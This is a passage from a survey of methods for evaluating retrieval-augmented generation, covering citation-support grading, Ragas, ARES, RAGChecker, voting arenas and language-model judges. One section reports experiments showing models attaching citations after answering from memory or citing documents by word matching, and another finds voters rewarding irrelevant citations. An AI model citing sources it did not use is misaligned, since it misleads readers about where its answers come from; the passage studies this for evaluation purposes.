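In 2024, NIST assessors and GPT-4o graded the same sentence-passage pairs from 45 runs. On 22 questions, the assessors graded from scratch and agreed with GPT-4o on 56% of 6,742 pairs. On another 14 questions, the assessors saw GPT-4o's grade first, and agreement rose to 72% of 4,165 pairs. The published totals for each grade imply a kappa of about 0.33 in the first case and 0.57 in the second. Some of that rise may come from assessors deferring to the model.

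Assessors working from scratch found no support in 35% of pairs, while GPT-4o found none in 18% and often chose partial support instead. The two still ranked runs similarly, with tau above 0.79 for both scores, so at most about one pair of runs in ten changed order.

To find out who was right when the grades differed, Thakur and colleagues had another person grade 537 of the disputed pairs. For the questions graded from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the NIST assessor 31% of the time. Assessors had sometimes missed a statement in the middle of a passage. One passage gave the ages of Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas as 19, but the assessor found no support for a sentence that repeated this. GPT-4o's mistakes included overlooking the end of a sentence and confusing police with security specialists.

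Many of the disagreements were therefore probably human errors. But the check relied on a single extra reader, and the sample left out every pair on which the assessor and GPT-4o had made the same mistake. This evidence is too limited to show that GPT-4o grades support better than trained assessors.

In 2025, the track used GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, as the automatic judge on 17 requests. Upadhyay and colleagues describe it as a reliable stand-in for ranking runs. The published weighted recall scores for the 55 runs judged both ways give a tau of 0.84, so 8% of pairs of runs changed order. The model scored every run higher than the assessors did, averaging 0.55 compared with their 0.42. Some runs gained much more than others, and one rose from 17th place to 6th.

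Agreement was lower on the RAGTIME track, where Lawrie and colleagues found a tau of 0.663 for sentence support, which means the model and the assessors ranked about 17% of system pairs in opposite order. The assessors were again stricter than the model. Across the three comparisons, automatic judges ranked systems fairly well on support but overstated how much of their text was supported.

### Wrong sources and missing citations

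An answer that accurately reports a false page, such as the outdated almanac on Alabama's districts, still gets a full support score. Liu and colleagues accept this but argue that deciding whether a statement is true is difficult for all but the simplest claims, whereas a citation lets readers judge the source for themselves. They concede that users may not check the source, particularly when an answer sounds confident.

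Min and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by using Wikipedia, a source that readers already trust, but it was sometimes inconsistent or incomplete. When they re-examined 30 of Perplexity's unsupported facts, they found one case in which Wikipedia's text and its own table disagreed about a film's awards. In seven others, the fact was missing from pages that should have mentioned it if it were true. "Unsupported" therefore covers both false statements and true ones that the chosen source omits.

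Conversely, a true sentence without a citation scores zero for recall. Liu and colleagues deliberately apply this rule even to "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another.

The rule is harder to defend when systems cite trivial things. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) includes an answer to the question of how long Gabby is in a coma in *The Choice*. Its five citations are all attached to the words "novel" and "the choice", and none to "three months", which the user wanted to know. The answer could still get a perfect average score over its citations. RAGTIME's rule that a nugget counts only with a supporting citation comes closer to what this user needs.

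### Citations attached after the fact

A model can also answer from memory and then look for a document to cite. Asked for the capital of Germany, it may answer "Berlin" without using the retrieved passages, then cite one that mentions the city. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document both supports the statement and influenced it. An answer can be faithful to the retrieved passages even if its citations fail this test.

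They tested Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to write cited answers, on questions from Natural Questions. The model first answered each question from five passages. The team then added a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different document, where it had no supporting context. The model answered again with the altered document among its passages. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the team checked whether the model now cited the altered document for it.

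The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when that document was a random one, 57% when it was relevant but uncited the first time, and 55% when the first answer had cited it for something else. Wallat and colleagues conclude that the model often chooses citations by matching words.

The experiment shows that a few planted words can attract a citation, but not that 57% of ordinary citations are afterthoughts, because the altered documents were designed to attract citations. The team tested only a compressed version of one model and assumed that an added phrase does not change how the model arrives at its answer.

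Defenders of support scores can reply that where a citation came from does not matter to a reader who opens the page and finds the statement there. The scores also detect the crude form of the practice. When Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer from memory and then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence, correctness on one dataset was close to that of ChatGPT with retrieved passages (38.3 against 40.4), but citation recall was much lower (26.7 against 73.6).

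Whether a system answers from the retrieved documents or from the model's memory matters to someone who wants to know how it will behave on new material. A company's internal documents may contradict what a model learned in training, and a model that answers from memory and adds citations afterwards could get those questions wrong even if it scored well on citation support elsewhere.

### Statements that lose their meaning when split

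Breaking an answer into small pieces makes each piece easier to check but can change its meaning. "He was 25 years old" can't be fully understood without the conversation around it, and the cited word "novel" in the answer about Gabby is not a claim. In FActScore, some facts become irrelevant because they depend on an earlier unsupported fact.

Checking facts separately can also miss the connections between them. One TREC answer said that the age difference was a significant factor in Taylor Swift's breakup with Jake Gyllenhaal. The cited passage gives both ages and quotes a source saying that Gyllenhaal could feel the difference. Separate facts about the ages and the breakup could all pass without anyone checking the claim that one helped cause the other. Given the whole sentence, the assessor chose full support and GPT-4o chose partial support.

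Rashkin and colleagues address this by spelling out the full meaning of each statement before checking it. This works when trained annotators do it. When a model rewrites the statements, its mistakes affect the score, and the added context makes the statements longer, which brings back the problem of partial support.

### Dependence on the entailment model

Automatic support scores also vary with the model that does the checking. Min and colleagues compared several ways of automating the last step of FActScore. Each automatic checker in the table uses passages retrieved from Wikipedia to label each fact true or false. The checker in the third row adds a second test, based on the probability a language model assigns to each word of the fact, and accepts a fact only if it passes both tests.

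| Checker | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| LLaMA 7B | 56.6 | 75.4 | 71.6 |
| LLaMA 7B with a second test | 41.1 | 58.7 | 61.6 |
| ChatGPT | 47.6 | 65.1 | 72.3 |

LLaMA 7B alone scored Perplexity almost exactly right but scored ChatGPT 17 points too high, wrongly ranking it first. The second test corrected that but made the Perplexity score 10 points too low. Min and colleagues report an error of under 2 points for their estimator, but achieving that for all three systems requires a different checker for Perplexity than for the other two. They advise running two versions of the estimator and reporting how well the results agree.

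Using the checker to improve answers also distorts its scores. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic citation recall. On one dataset, the automatic score rose by 8.6 points, from 75.3 to 83.9, but the human score rose by only 4.6, from 74.7 to 79.3. The selection improved the citations, but about half of the apparent gain came from answers that suited the entailment model.

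In *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mody (2026) found that citation precision can depend heavily on which text the citations are checked against. Some systems shorten the retrieved passages before the model writes its answer, so the citations point to summaries. With one summariser, citation precision was 0.86 against the summaries and 0.12 against the original passages.

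The second figure is uncertain because the summaries did not record where their content came from. An entailment model searched for matching source text and found it for only about 41% of the summary units. The same model then scored the citations, and nobody compared its scores with human judgments. The gap still matters to readers, who would normally open the original page rather than a summary inside the system.

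The way a standard metric is coded can change its result. Mody's program at first credited a citation that supported its sentence on its own, even when the entailment model rejected the cited passages taken together. ALCE's definition does not allow this. Correcting the error lowered citation precision for uncompressed passages from 0.562 to 0.509, with the same answers and the same entailment model.

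## The case for scoring retrieval and generation separately

A developer can see from poor citation scores that something is wrong, but not what to repair. Search may have missed the right page, or the model may have received the page and ignored it. *RAGXplain* (Cohen, Houri and colleagues, 2026) points out that errors in retrieval and generation can mask each other, so even technical teams struggle to locate a fault from the final answer. A customer choosing between finished systems can manage with one number, as *RAGCHECKER* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) notes, but a developer needs to know what caused the errors. Engineers therefore separately score the passages that search found, how the model used them, and how well the answer fits the question.

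### How Ragas scores the parts

Ragas is an open-source library that prompts a language model to produce these scores. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, designed it to work without gold answers, because developers usually have none for their own documents. It began with three scores:

- Faithfulness is the share of statements in the answer that the retrieved passages support. One prompt splits the answer into short statements, and another asks for a yes or no on each.
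- Answer relevance measures how directly the answer addresses the question. The model reads only the answer and writes several questions that it could be answering. Ragas turns these and the real question into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and averages their similarity to the real question.
- Context relevance is the share of sentences in the retrieved passages that help to answer the question, so surplus text lowers it.

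Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe two further scores for retrieval in *ragR*, a version of Ragas for the programming language R. Context recall is the share of statements in a gold answer that the retrieved passages support. Context precision is higher when useful passages are ranked first. For each useful passage, it takes the share of passages up to and including that one that are useful, then averages these shares. If only the first and third passages are useful, the score is (1/1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83, however many useless passages follow.

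The example of Alabama's congressional districts shows how the scores work together. The gold answer is seven, but search returned a sentence about food tax and an outdated almanac page listing eight districts. Suppose that the system answers, "Alabama has eight congressional districts, and each elects two members." The answer contains two statements:

1. Alabama has eight congressional districts. The almanac supports this.
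2. Each district elects two members. Neither passage supports this.

Faithfulness is 1/2 = 0.5. Without the second statement it would be 1, although the answer would still be wrong, and the correct answer "seven" would score 0 for faithfulness. Context recall shows the problem with search. It is 0/1 = 0 because neither passage supports the gold answer's only statement. Answer relevance would probably be high for both wrong answers, because it doesn't measure whether an answer is true. It would probably be low for "seven", because the model could not guess the question from that word alone.

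### Trained judges with a statistical correction

Ragas uses the same prompts for every collection of documents and gives no margin of error. *ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023) addresses both problems. A language model writes questions and answers from the developer's own passages, along with bad examples, such as answers that contradict the passage. Three small classifiers then learn from these examples to judge context relevance, faithfulness and answer relevance.

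Because the classifiers make mistakes, people also label at least 150 examples, and ARES uses these labels to correct the average:

corrected score = classifier's average on all answers + (people's average − classifier's average) on the labelled answers

Suppose a classifier passes 80% of 5,000 answers. On 200 labelled answers, it passes 78%, while people pass 70%. The corrected score is 80 + (70 − 78) = 72%. This method, called prediction-powered inference, also gives a confidence interval.

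The correction can produce an accurate average even when the judge is often wrong about individual replies. On chatbot replies from the attribution study by Rashkin and colleagues, ARES estimated that 47.8% were faithful, close to the human figure of 45.8%. Its classifier judged only 62.5% of the replies correctly, so a developer could trust the average but could not rely on the classifier to find the unfaithful replies. The classifiers also transferred poorly to very different material. After training on Natural Questions, they ranked systems with a tau of only 0.33 in other languages and 0.28 on computer code.

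### Sorting claims by where they came from

RAGChecker, from a team led by Amazon, requires a gold answer and uses it to trace errors. A model splits both the response and the gold answer into claims, much as FActScore splits biographies, and checks each claim against the other text and the passages. Each claim in the response then belongs to one of four groups:

| | A passage contains the claim | No passage contains it |
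|---|---|---|
| The gold answer contains it | Correct use of evidence | Self-knowledge (the model's memory) |
| The gold answer lacks it | Noise sensitivity | Hallucination |

Two further scores use the claims in the gold answer. Claim recall, like context recall in Ragas, is the share of these claims that the retrieved passages contain. Context utilisation is the share of the gold-answer claims found in the passages that also appear in the response.

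When GPT-4 answered from passages found by BM25, 61.0% of its claims were in the gold answer. Another 30.3% were in the passages but not in the gold answer, and 8.7% were in neither. RAGChecker counts both groups as errors, although some of the claims may be true details that the gold answer omits. Many of the gold answers are short answers that GPT-4 expanded into prose, and they may well leave out useful information.

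### Telling a search fault from a model fault

Ru and colleagues tested every combination of two search methods and four models on ten datasets. The table shows average scores, in percent, for four of these eight systems. E5-Mistral is a search method that compares embeddings. Llama 3 8B is a much smaller model than GPT-4. F1 combines precision and recall over claims.

| Search and model | Claim recall | Context utilisation | Faithfulness | F1 |
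|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 54.9 | 88.4 | 42.1 |
| E5-Mistral, Llama 3 8B | 83.5 | 55.0 | 92.7 | 45.0 |
| BM25, GPT-4 | 74.0 | 61.4 | 87.9 | 50.3 |
| E5-Mistral, GPT-4 | 83.5 | 60.4 | 92.9 | 52.7 |

Better search raises claim recall by 9.5 points but barely changes context utilisation. A better model raises context utilisation by 5 to 7 points but cannot change claim recall, because it receives the same passages. Low claim recall therefore suggests a problem with search, and low context utilisation suggests a problem with the model. For the system in the first row, replacing the model improves F1 about three times as much as replacing the search method.

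Faithfulness is less useful for diagnosis than its definition suggests. RAGChecker classes it as a score for the model, but in these results it rose by 4 to 5 points with better search and hardly changed with a better model, probably because a model given incomplete passages fills the gaps from memory. A developer who replaced the model after faithfulness fell from 93% to 88% might be changing the wrong component if the problem was in the search.

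A final score can also hide a model's failure to decline when search misses the labelled passage. In *The RAT* (2026), von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues gave three small open-weight models the same search results for Natural Questions, and the models answered 23.9%, 24.2% and 24.3% of the questions correctly. Search had found the labelled passage for only 34.7% of the questions. They counted a model as behaving properly if it answered correctly with that passage and declined without it. Apertus 8B did so 16.4% of the time, Gemma 3 12B 41.4% and Qwen3.5 9B 49.6%. Without the passage, Apertus declined only 3.9% of the time and Qwen 51.3%. Qwen reached nearly the same accuracy with fewer attempts because its answers were right more often.

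These percentages depend on strict scoring rules. An answer had to match the gold string without normalisation, so the accuracy figures are probably too low. Retrieval counted as a failure if the labelled passage was missing, even if another passage contained the answer. Brehme, Ströhle and Breu (2025), in *Can LLMs Be Trusted for Evaluating RAG Systems?*, describe this as a common problem with labelled datasets. A model that answered properly from an unlabelled passage would be marked as misbehaving.

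Ragas handles justified refusals badly. Rehman and colleagues explain that "I don't know" scores zero on answer relevance and contains no statements to check for faithfulness. Qwen's refusals would therefore lower its answer relevance score even when it was right to refuse.

### The developers' own tests

Es and colleagues report that Ragas matched human judgments of faithfulness 95% of the time, and Cohen and colleagues cite this figure in support of their own scores. The figure comes from WikiEval, a dataset built from 50 Wikipedia pages about events too recent for ChatGPT's training data. ChatGPT wrote a question about each page and answered it twice, once with the page's introduction and once without. Two annotators chose the more faithful answer, and Ragas matched them if it scored that answer higher.

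Choosing the more faithful answer was easy, because one answer was based on the page and the other came from a model that had not learned about the event. Ragas still improved on simply asking ChatGPT to choose, which matched people's judgements only 54% of the time. Ragas agreed with people 78% of the time on answer relevance, where ChatGPT had written one answer to be incomplete, and 70% on context relevance, where one passage contained extra sentences. *RAG-Zeval* (2025) still uses WikiEval to test judgements of faithfulness.

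Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested ARES on ten real systems and reported a tau of 0.91 for context relevance and 0.97 for answer relevance. Each system retrieved only one passage, and an answer counted as correct if it contained the gold string. The 0.97 therefore measures agreement with string matching on short answers and is little evidence of how ARES would perform on long ones.

In a harder test, Ru and colleagues took 280 questions, each with responses from two of their eight systems, and asked two annotators how much better one response was than the other. They correlated these preferences with the difference between the two responses' automatic scores. The table shows the correlations for overall quality. ROUGE-L is an old measure of word overlap, TruLens is another evaluation library, and Ragas answer similarity compares the embeddings of the response and the gold answer.

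| Score | Uses a gold answer | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Ragas faithfulness | No | 0.08 |
| ARES faithfulness | No | 0.09 |
| Ragas answer relevance | No | 0.10 |
| ARES answer relevance | No | 0.18 |
| TruLens answer relevance | No | 0.35 |
| ROUGE-L | Yes | 0.43 |
| Ragas answer similarity | Yes | 0.48 |
| RAGChecker | Yes | 0.62 |
| The other annotator | | 0.70 |

The scores that most closely match people's preferences all use a gold answer. The design of the study probably favoured them, because annotators also read critiques in which GPT-4 compared each response with the gold answer. The ARES figures may not apply to the full method, which uses trained classifiers with a correction, because the paper describes these scores as prompts to a language model. The low figure for faithfulness is partly to be expected, because a faithful answer can be incomplete or wrong, and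 because all eight systems had average faithfulness between 88% and 96%, which leaves little difference to detect.

### A test on business documents

RAGChecker's developers ran that comparison themselves. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, July 2026) reports a test by someone who had built none of the libraries. Brabant works at the telecoms company Orange, which was developing a system to answer questions in French from 479 internal documents. Employees wrote 96 questions with reference answers and marked the text that contained each answer. The documents did not answer 15 of the questions, so the system should have responded that it did not know. The system combined BM25 with embedding search and gave the best five passages to GPT-3.5.

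Two evaluators graded each response from 1 to 5. A 5 meant a factual, relevant answer with the right amount of detail, and a 4 meant a factual answer with too much or too little detail. A 3 meant small errors or an unnecessary "I don't know", a 2 meant a factual error, and a 1 meant an off-topic response. The evaluators' grades had a correlation of 0.85. Brabant compared the average of the two grades with scores from Ragas, DeepEval, RAGChecker and Opik.

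RAGChecker's scores for the whole answer, especially recall, correlated very strongly with the human grades. METEOR, a word-overlap measure that many consider obsolete, also did surprisingly well. The four faithfulness and hallucination scores correlated weakly, as Brabant expected, because they do not use the reference answer. Opik's moderation score, which checks for harmful content, did not correlate with the human grades.

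Brabant measured search by the share of the marked words that appeared in the five passages. DeepEval's contextual precision correlated above 0.5 with this share, although it does not use the marked text. Ragas's scores that use no language model did very poorly, probably because they compare strings of very different lengths.

One result made Brabant doubt the method. The share of marked words correlated with the answers' grades at only 0.35, while RAGChecker's claim recall, which is also meant to measure search, correlated at nearly 0.7. Better search leads to better answers, but Brabant found it implausible that this alone explained such a strong correlation. Claim recall may partly reflect how easy the questions are. A score that measured only question difficulty would correlate with the grades, because easy questions tend to get good answers, but it would be useless for comparing systems,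 since every system would get the same score.

Testing a single system makes it impossible to separate these explanations. Brabant therefore uses the results only to rule out scores with poor correlations, does not rank the libraries, and recommends testing at least two systems. The study by Ru and colleagues avoids this problem because it compares two answers to the same question. Brabant's sample is also small. With 96 questions, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.33 to 0.64.

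### Why the figures for one score differ

A faithfulness metric can look excellent or nearly useless depending on how many unfaithful answers a test contains. In WikiEval, one answer in each pair was unfaithful by design. Rehman and colleagues checked 383 statements from answers to 90 questions, all of which the source documents could answer, and nearly all the statements were supported. Their version of Ragas agreed with two annotators on 90% to 93% of the statements, but kappa was only 0.26, −0.01 and 0.30 on the three documents, compared with 0.60 to 0.75 between the annotators themselves. Developers need the metric to find unsupported statements, but Ragas and the annotators seldom flagged the same ones.

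How well a score detects errors also depends on the type of error. Mehta, Ojo and Curry, in *Understanding the gap in evaluation frameworks and metrics for RAG-based question-answering system*, used a language model to alter correct answers, sometimes changing their meaning. They measured how well each score separated harmless changes from harmful ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Faithfulness reached 0.85 when the changes involved numbers but only 0.54 when they involved negation. Context precision and context recall were at 0.5 for most types of change, and Mehta and colleagues suggest excluding them. These two scores should not have changed, because they grade the retrieved passages, which the test did not alter.

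Two tests of "Ragas" may also use different judges and prompts. The original used GPT-3.5, Ru and colleagues used Llama 3 70B, and the R version uses GPT-4o mini. Changing only the prompt can matter a lot. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested context relevance on six datasets, Ragas with GPT-3.5 judged about 15% to 36% of cases correctly. The same model judged about 60% to 84% correctly with a prompt that included examples. Part of the gap may come from the definition, since Ragas marks a passage down for every surplus sentence even if the passage contains the answer. The Ragas scores still ranked the test systems well, with a tau between 0.72 and 0.94, probably because a judge can be too strict with every system and still rank them correctly.

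## The case for asking people which answer they prefer

The scores described so far compare an answer with another text, such as a gold answer, a list of facts or the cited documents. Supporters of human preference say that because systems write answers for people, people should choose between answers to their own questions, without an answer key. King, Miroyan and Wu, who helped build the voting site Search Arena, point out that users often want comparisons, recommendations or explanations, which have no single right answer. They argue that only real people can judge what is helpful in such cases.

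Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) add in *Search Arena* that only the person who asked a question knows what they wanted, which is a reason to have that person judge the answers. For example, someone looking for the best laptop for machine learning under $1,500 may care about weight or noise without mentioning either, and an answer key written by a stranger would leave out those preferences.

### Turning votes into a ranking

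A voting site shows a user two answers to the same question, hides which systems wrote them, and asks which is better. Counting wins would be unfair, because some systems meet stronger opponents than others. Most sites therefore use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each system a rating R and assumes that

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A computer then finds the ratings that make the actual votes most probable. The predicted chance of winning depends only on the gap between two ratings. Equal ratings mean an even chance, and a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance.

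Suppose system A beats system B in 75 votes out of 100, B beats system C in 60 out of 100, and voters never compare A with C. The odds are 3 to 1 for A over B and 1.5 to 1 for B over C, so the model predicts odds of 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 to 1 for A over C, or an 82% chance that A wins. If C's rating is set at 1000, B's is 1070 and A's is 1261. The prediction assumes that one number describes a system's strength against every opponent. If voters did compare A with C and A won less often than predicted, the fitted ratings would be a compromise between the three sets of votes.

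Arena, the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena, treats the model as a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. This makes it possible to add features of the answers themselves:

ln(odds that A beats B) = (R_A − R_B) × ln(10) / 400 + β × d

Here d is the difference between the two answers in some feature, such as length, divided by its typical size. The regression estimates β along with the ratings. If the feature is length and β is positive, the longer of two answers from equally rated systems wins more often, and the ratings no longer include that advantage. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied this method to ordinary chatbots after users wondered why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low. It controlled for length and for formatting such as headers, bold text and lists, and the ranking changed.

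### Search Arena

Search Arena opened in March 2025 as a tab on the Chatbot Arena site for systems that search the web. In seven weeks, 11,650 people in 136 countries held 24,069 conversations and cast 12,652 votes. They could vote for either of two answers, a tie or "both are bad", and about a fifth of conversations had more than one question. Companies format citations differently, which could reveal a system's identity, so the site randomly showed answers in either the original format or a common one. The format made little difference to the ranking.

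Miroyan and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to sort the questions by purpose. Only 19.3% asked for a specific fact. The others asked for things like analysis, advice or a summary of several sources. The questions were written in about 70 languages and averaged 57 words, compared with 16 in SimpleQA and 103 in BrowseComp.

The published ratings cover 12 search systems from Perplexity, Google and OpenAI. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (1151) and Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro (1150) tied for first, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini came last (973). By the formula above, either leader would beat GPT-4o mini about 74% of the time. Systems that reasoned before answering generally did well. Giving Perplexity's Sonar Pro more web content raised its average win rate from 57.6% to 63.9%, but the same change made no significant difference for GPT-4o.

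### Length, citations and sources

Voters preferred longer answers, with a coefficient of 0.334 for length. The coefficient was 0.156 for questions asking for a specific fact, so voters cared less about length when a short answer was enough.

The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209. Assuming d is measured in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation ahead in citations would win about 55% of votes against an equally good system, an advantage of about 36 rating points. An answer one standard deviation longer would win about 58%. In an earlier analysis of 7,000 votes, Arena found that both effects remained significant when it controlled for length, citations and sources together, so people don't prefer answers with more citations only because those answers are longer.

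The type of source mattered less. Miroyan and colleagues found small positive coefficients for technical sites such as Stack Overflow (0.073), community platforms and blogs such as Substack (0.061) and social media (0.057). The coefficient for Wikipedia was negative (−0.071). After reading some of the losing answers, the team suggested that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or too slow to cover current events. In one example, a user who asked about sports news preferred an answer that cited a news outlet's sports pages.

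They then tested whether voters reward citations that do not support the claims they are attached to. They sampled about 100 conversations for each of eight purposes and collected over 20,000 cited web pages. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, split each answer into claims with their citations and labelled each page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. They included the count of each label in the regression. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

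The nearly equal coefficients suggest that voters respond to the presence of citations and seldom open the pages. But the three labels don't allow for partial support. Among the irrelevant citations, the team found some inferred claims that deviated only subtly from the source, which a reader might reasonably accept. The results are also correlations, since nobody tested whether adding useless citations to an answer won it more votes.

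King and colleagues present the same preference more favourably, as evidence that transparency earns trust. They say that references make an answer feel credible even if nobody clicks on them. The result for irrelevant citations undermines this reading, because references that nobody checks can create the same trust even when they don't support the answer.

### Models with and without search

Miroyan and colleagues also tested whether people prefer answers backed by search when they are not expecting them. In the ordinary chat arena, they compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without search, and hid the citations so that they would not sway votes. Of 544 votes, 143 favoured the search version, 156 favoured the version without search and 245 were ties, so there was no significant difference overall. Voters did prefer the search version for factual questions (p = 0.012), and there was weak evidence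 that they preferred the version without search for tasks such as rewriting text (p = 0.077).

In Search Arena, Gemini without search was compared with all the search systems. It won 90 votes, lost 126 and tied 99 (p = 0.009), and did worst on factual questions. Its opponents were different models, so the result does not isolate the effect of search. As a rough comparison, Gemini won 42% of the votes that were not ties without search, while its search version averaged 66.7% in the same arena. The questions people bring to a search tool apparently need current information that a model's memory lacks.

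### RAG-QA Arena

*RAG-QA Arena* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares each system's answer with one written by a person instead of one from another system. Annotators started from a dataset of short answers copied from documents and combined them into one coherent answer per question. For the question "why should a company go public?", the annotator merged three forum posts into two sentences about raising money and rewarding employees who own shares. The test set has about 16,000 questions in seven fields.

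For 700 questions, three annotators chose between pairs of answers, prioritizing truthfulness, then helpfulness and completeness. They preferred GPT-4's answers to the copied short answers by 78.1% to 13.7%, but preferred the new human answers to GPT-4's by 59.1% to 29.9%. The two sets of human answers contained largely the same facts, so much of GPT-4's advantage over the copied short answers came from writing in connected prose.

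GPT-4 judged the answer pairs in the full test. Its average verdicts were close to the annotators', but it agreed with them only moderately on individual pairs (kappa about 0.44 when one answer came from a model and the other from a person). GPT-4o did best of the 11 models. Given ten retrieved passages, it won 41.3% of its comparisons with human answers, which won 55.0%.

The results also agree with the Bradley-Terry formula. With five passages, GPT-4o won 36.9% of comparisons against human answers and tied 4.1%. Counting a tie as half a win, the human answers won 61%. They were rated 1144 and GPT-4o's answers 1066, and the formula also gives a 61% win rate for a gap of 78 points.

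Comparing each of eleven systems with the same human answer takes 11 comparisons per question, while comparing every pair of systems takes 55. When Han and colleagues added the comparisons between every pair for 1,400 questions, the ranking stayed the same.

The length of the human answers may have affected the scores. GPT-4o's win rate was highest in biomedicine (52.9%), where the human answers averaged 30 words, and lowest on lifestyle questions (25.1%), where they averaged almost 100. Science is an exception, with human answers of 92 words and a win rate of 42.8%. The judge had instructions to reward completeness, so these figures do not show whether it preferred longer answers or answers with more facts.

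### Results in 2026

Search Arena has grown quickly. By 26 March 2026, Arena (2026) had collected 335,858 votes on 23 models. An Anthropic model led with a rating of 1254, ahead of a Google model at 1219. CodeSOTA's *Live Elo Rankings*, which copied the previous month's ratings with the models' names, lists Claude Opus 4.6 as that month's leader. The 35-point gap means the leader would win about 55% of votes against the runner-up. The models in second to eighth place were within 12 points of each other, and Arena listed each one's possible rank as anywhere from second to eighth.

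These ratings predate the current generation of models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists eight more models added to the search ranking on 13 October, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

Small gaps between models' ratings make rankings fragile. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the votes whose removal would most change a Bradley-Terry ranking. On data from ordinary chatbots, removing 0.003% of the votes could change which models ranked at the top. This is a worst case, since they chose the votes deliberately, but it is a good reason to treat close ratings as ties.

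Long research reports are harder for people to compare, because reading two of them takes time. *DR-Arena* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces human voters with a language model, Gemini 3 Pro. The model writes questions from live web pages, grades two agents' answers against a checklist drawn from those pages, and gives the agents harder questions until one clearly wins. Its ranking of six agents matched Search Arena's except for one swap, giving a rank correlation of 0.94.

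That agreement is less impressive than it looks, because five of the six agents were within 17 points of each other in Search Arena. The two that swapped places, Claude Opus 4.1 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, were five points apart. The team suggested that voters had overlooked invented numbers in Claude's well-written answers, but a gap that small could easily be chance. iNLP Lab's later *Leaderboard* covers 15 models and 1,303 matches, and Claude Opus 4.6 leads it with 1205 points, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro with 1192 and GPT-5.4 with 1170.

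### Whether voters reward accuracy

The most serious objection is that people vote without checking facts. The evidence on irrelevant citations supports this, as does *Style Over Substance*, in which Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models judge deliberately flawed answers. The judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

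Supporters can reply that the votes are not random, since experts who re-judged 100 pairs of answers usually agreed with the user, and that accuracy needs a separate test. Miroyan and colleagues treat the winning answer as the one closer to the user's personal preference, not necessarily the correct one, and recommend adding measures of factual accuracy and citation support.

A separate test may rank systems very differently. The team ran SimpleQA questions through ten search systems, using the same 500 questions for each.

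| System | Search Arena win rate (%) | SimpleQA accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.7 | 90.6 |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 66.6 | 91.8 |
| Sonar Pro (more web content) | 63.7 | 93.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41.7 | 89.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 29.3 | 91.2 |

GPT-4o mini answered slightly more SimpleQA questions correctly than Gemini 2.5 Pro but won less than half as often in the arena. All ten systems scored between 89% and 93% on SimpleQA, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so the test could barely separate them. Supporters of voting can argue that it measures differences SimpleQA no longer detects. Critics can reply that votes may reflect an answer's length and citations, so a user who needs a date or a drug dose should not rely on them to choose a system.

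### Separating style from substance

Adding length and citations to the regression seems to address the complaint that style sways voters. When Miroyan and colleagues controlled for these and for types of source, the systems' ratings moved closer together, so these features accounted for much of the gap.

A longer answer may also be more complete, and one with more citations may draw on more evidence. Removing the effect of length and citation count from the ratings therefore removes some real quality too. Arena has the same problem with its control for emotional tone, and acknowledges that a positive tone may go along with better answers.

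Since August 2025, Arena's main search ranking has used the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, without style controls. Arena explained that style affects votes differently in search than in ordinary chat and that it wanted to study the difference. The published ratings therefore include any advantage a system gains from longer answers or more citations. Arena does correct for other biases. It has filtered out users with anomalous voting patterns since September 2025, and in May 2026 it added a control for voters' tendency to favour the answer on the left in battles inserted into ordinary chats.

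### Better answers and good answers

A vote identifies the better of two answers, even if both are poor. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the gaps between ratings, so adding 100 points to every rating would leave its predictions unchanged, and no particular rating means that a system is good enough to use. Search Arena voters can choose "both are bad", but the ratings can't reflect this.

RAG-QA Arena partly solves this by using human answers as a fixed standard. A system that wins half of its comparisons is about as good as the annotators, at least in the judge's opinion. But this method again relies on reference answers, which can go out of date. The annotators also wrote their answers from a fixed set of documents, so a system that finds something better elsewhere may lose for including it.

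## Can a language model replace the human judge?

Nugget matching, citation checks and some preference tests already use a language model for work that people used to do. The automatic verdicts usually rank whole systems much as people do but agree less well with people on single answers. Researchers disagree about whether this is good enough to replace human judges. They have debated the question most fully for relevance judgements, the grades for how well a passage serves a question. TREC scores search systems with these grades, and AutoNuggetizer uses them to choose the passages it draws nuggets from.

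### The case for automatic judgements

Human grading is slow. A typical TREC track needs six trained assessors working full-time for several weeks, according to *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (Mohtadi, Roitero and colleagues, 2025). Microsoft's search engine Bing has used language models for some of its grading since late 2022. *UMBRELA* (2024) introduced a free copy of Bing's method that runs on GPT-4o.

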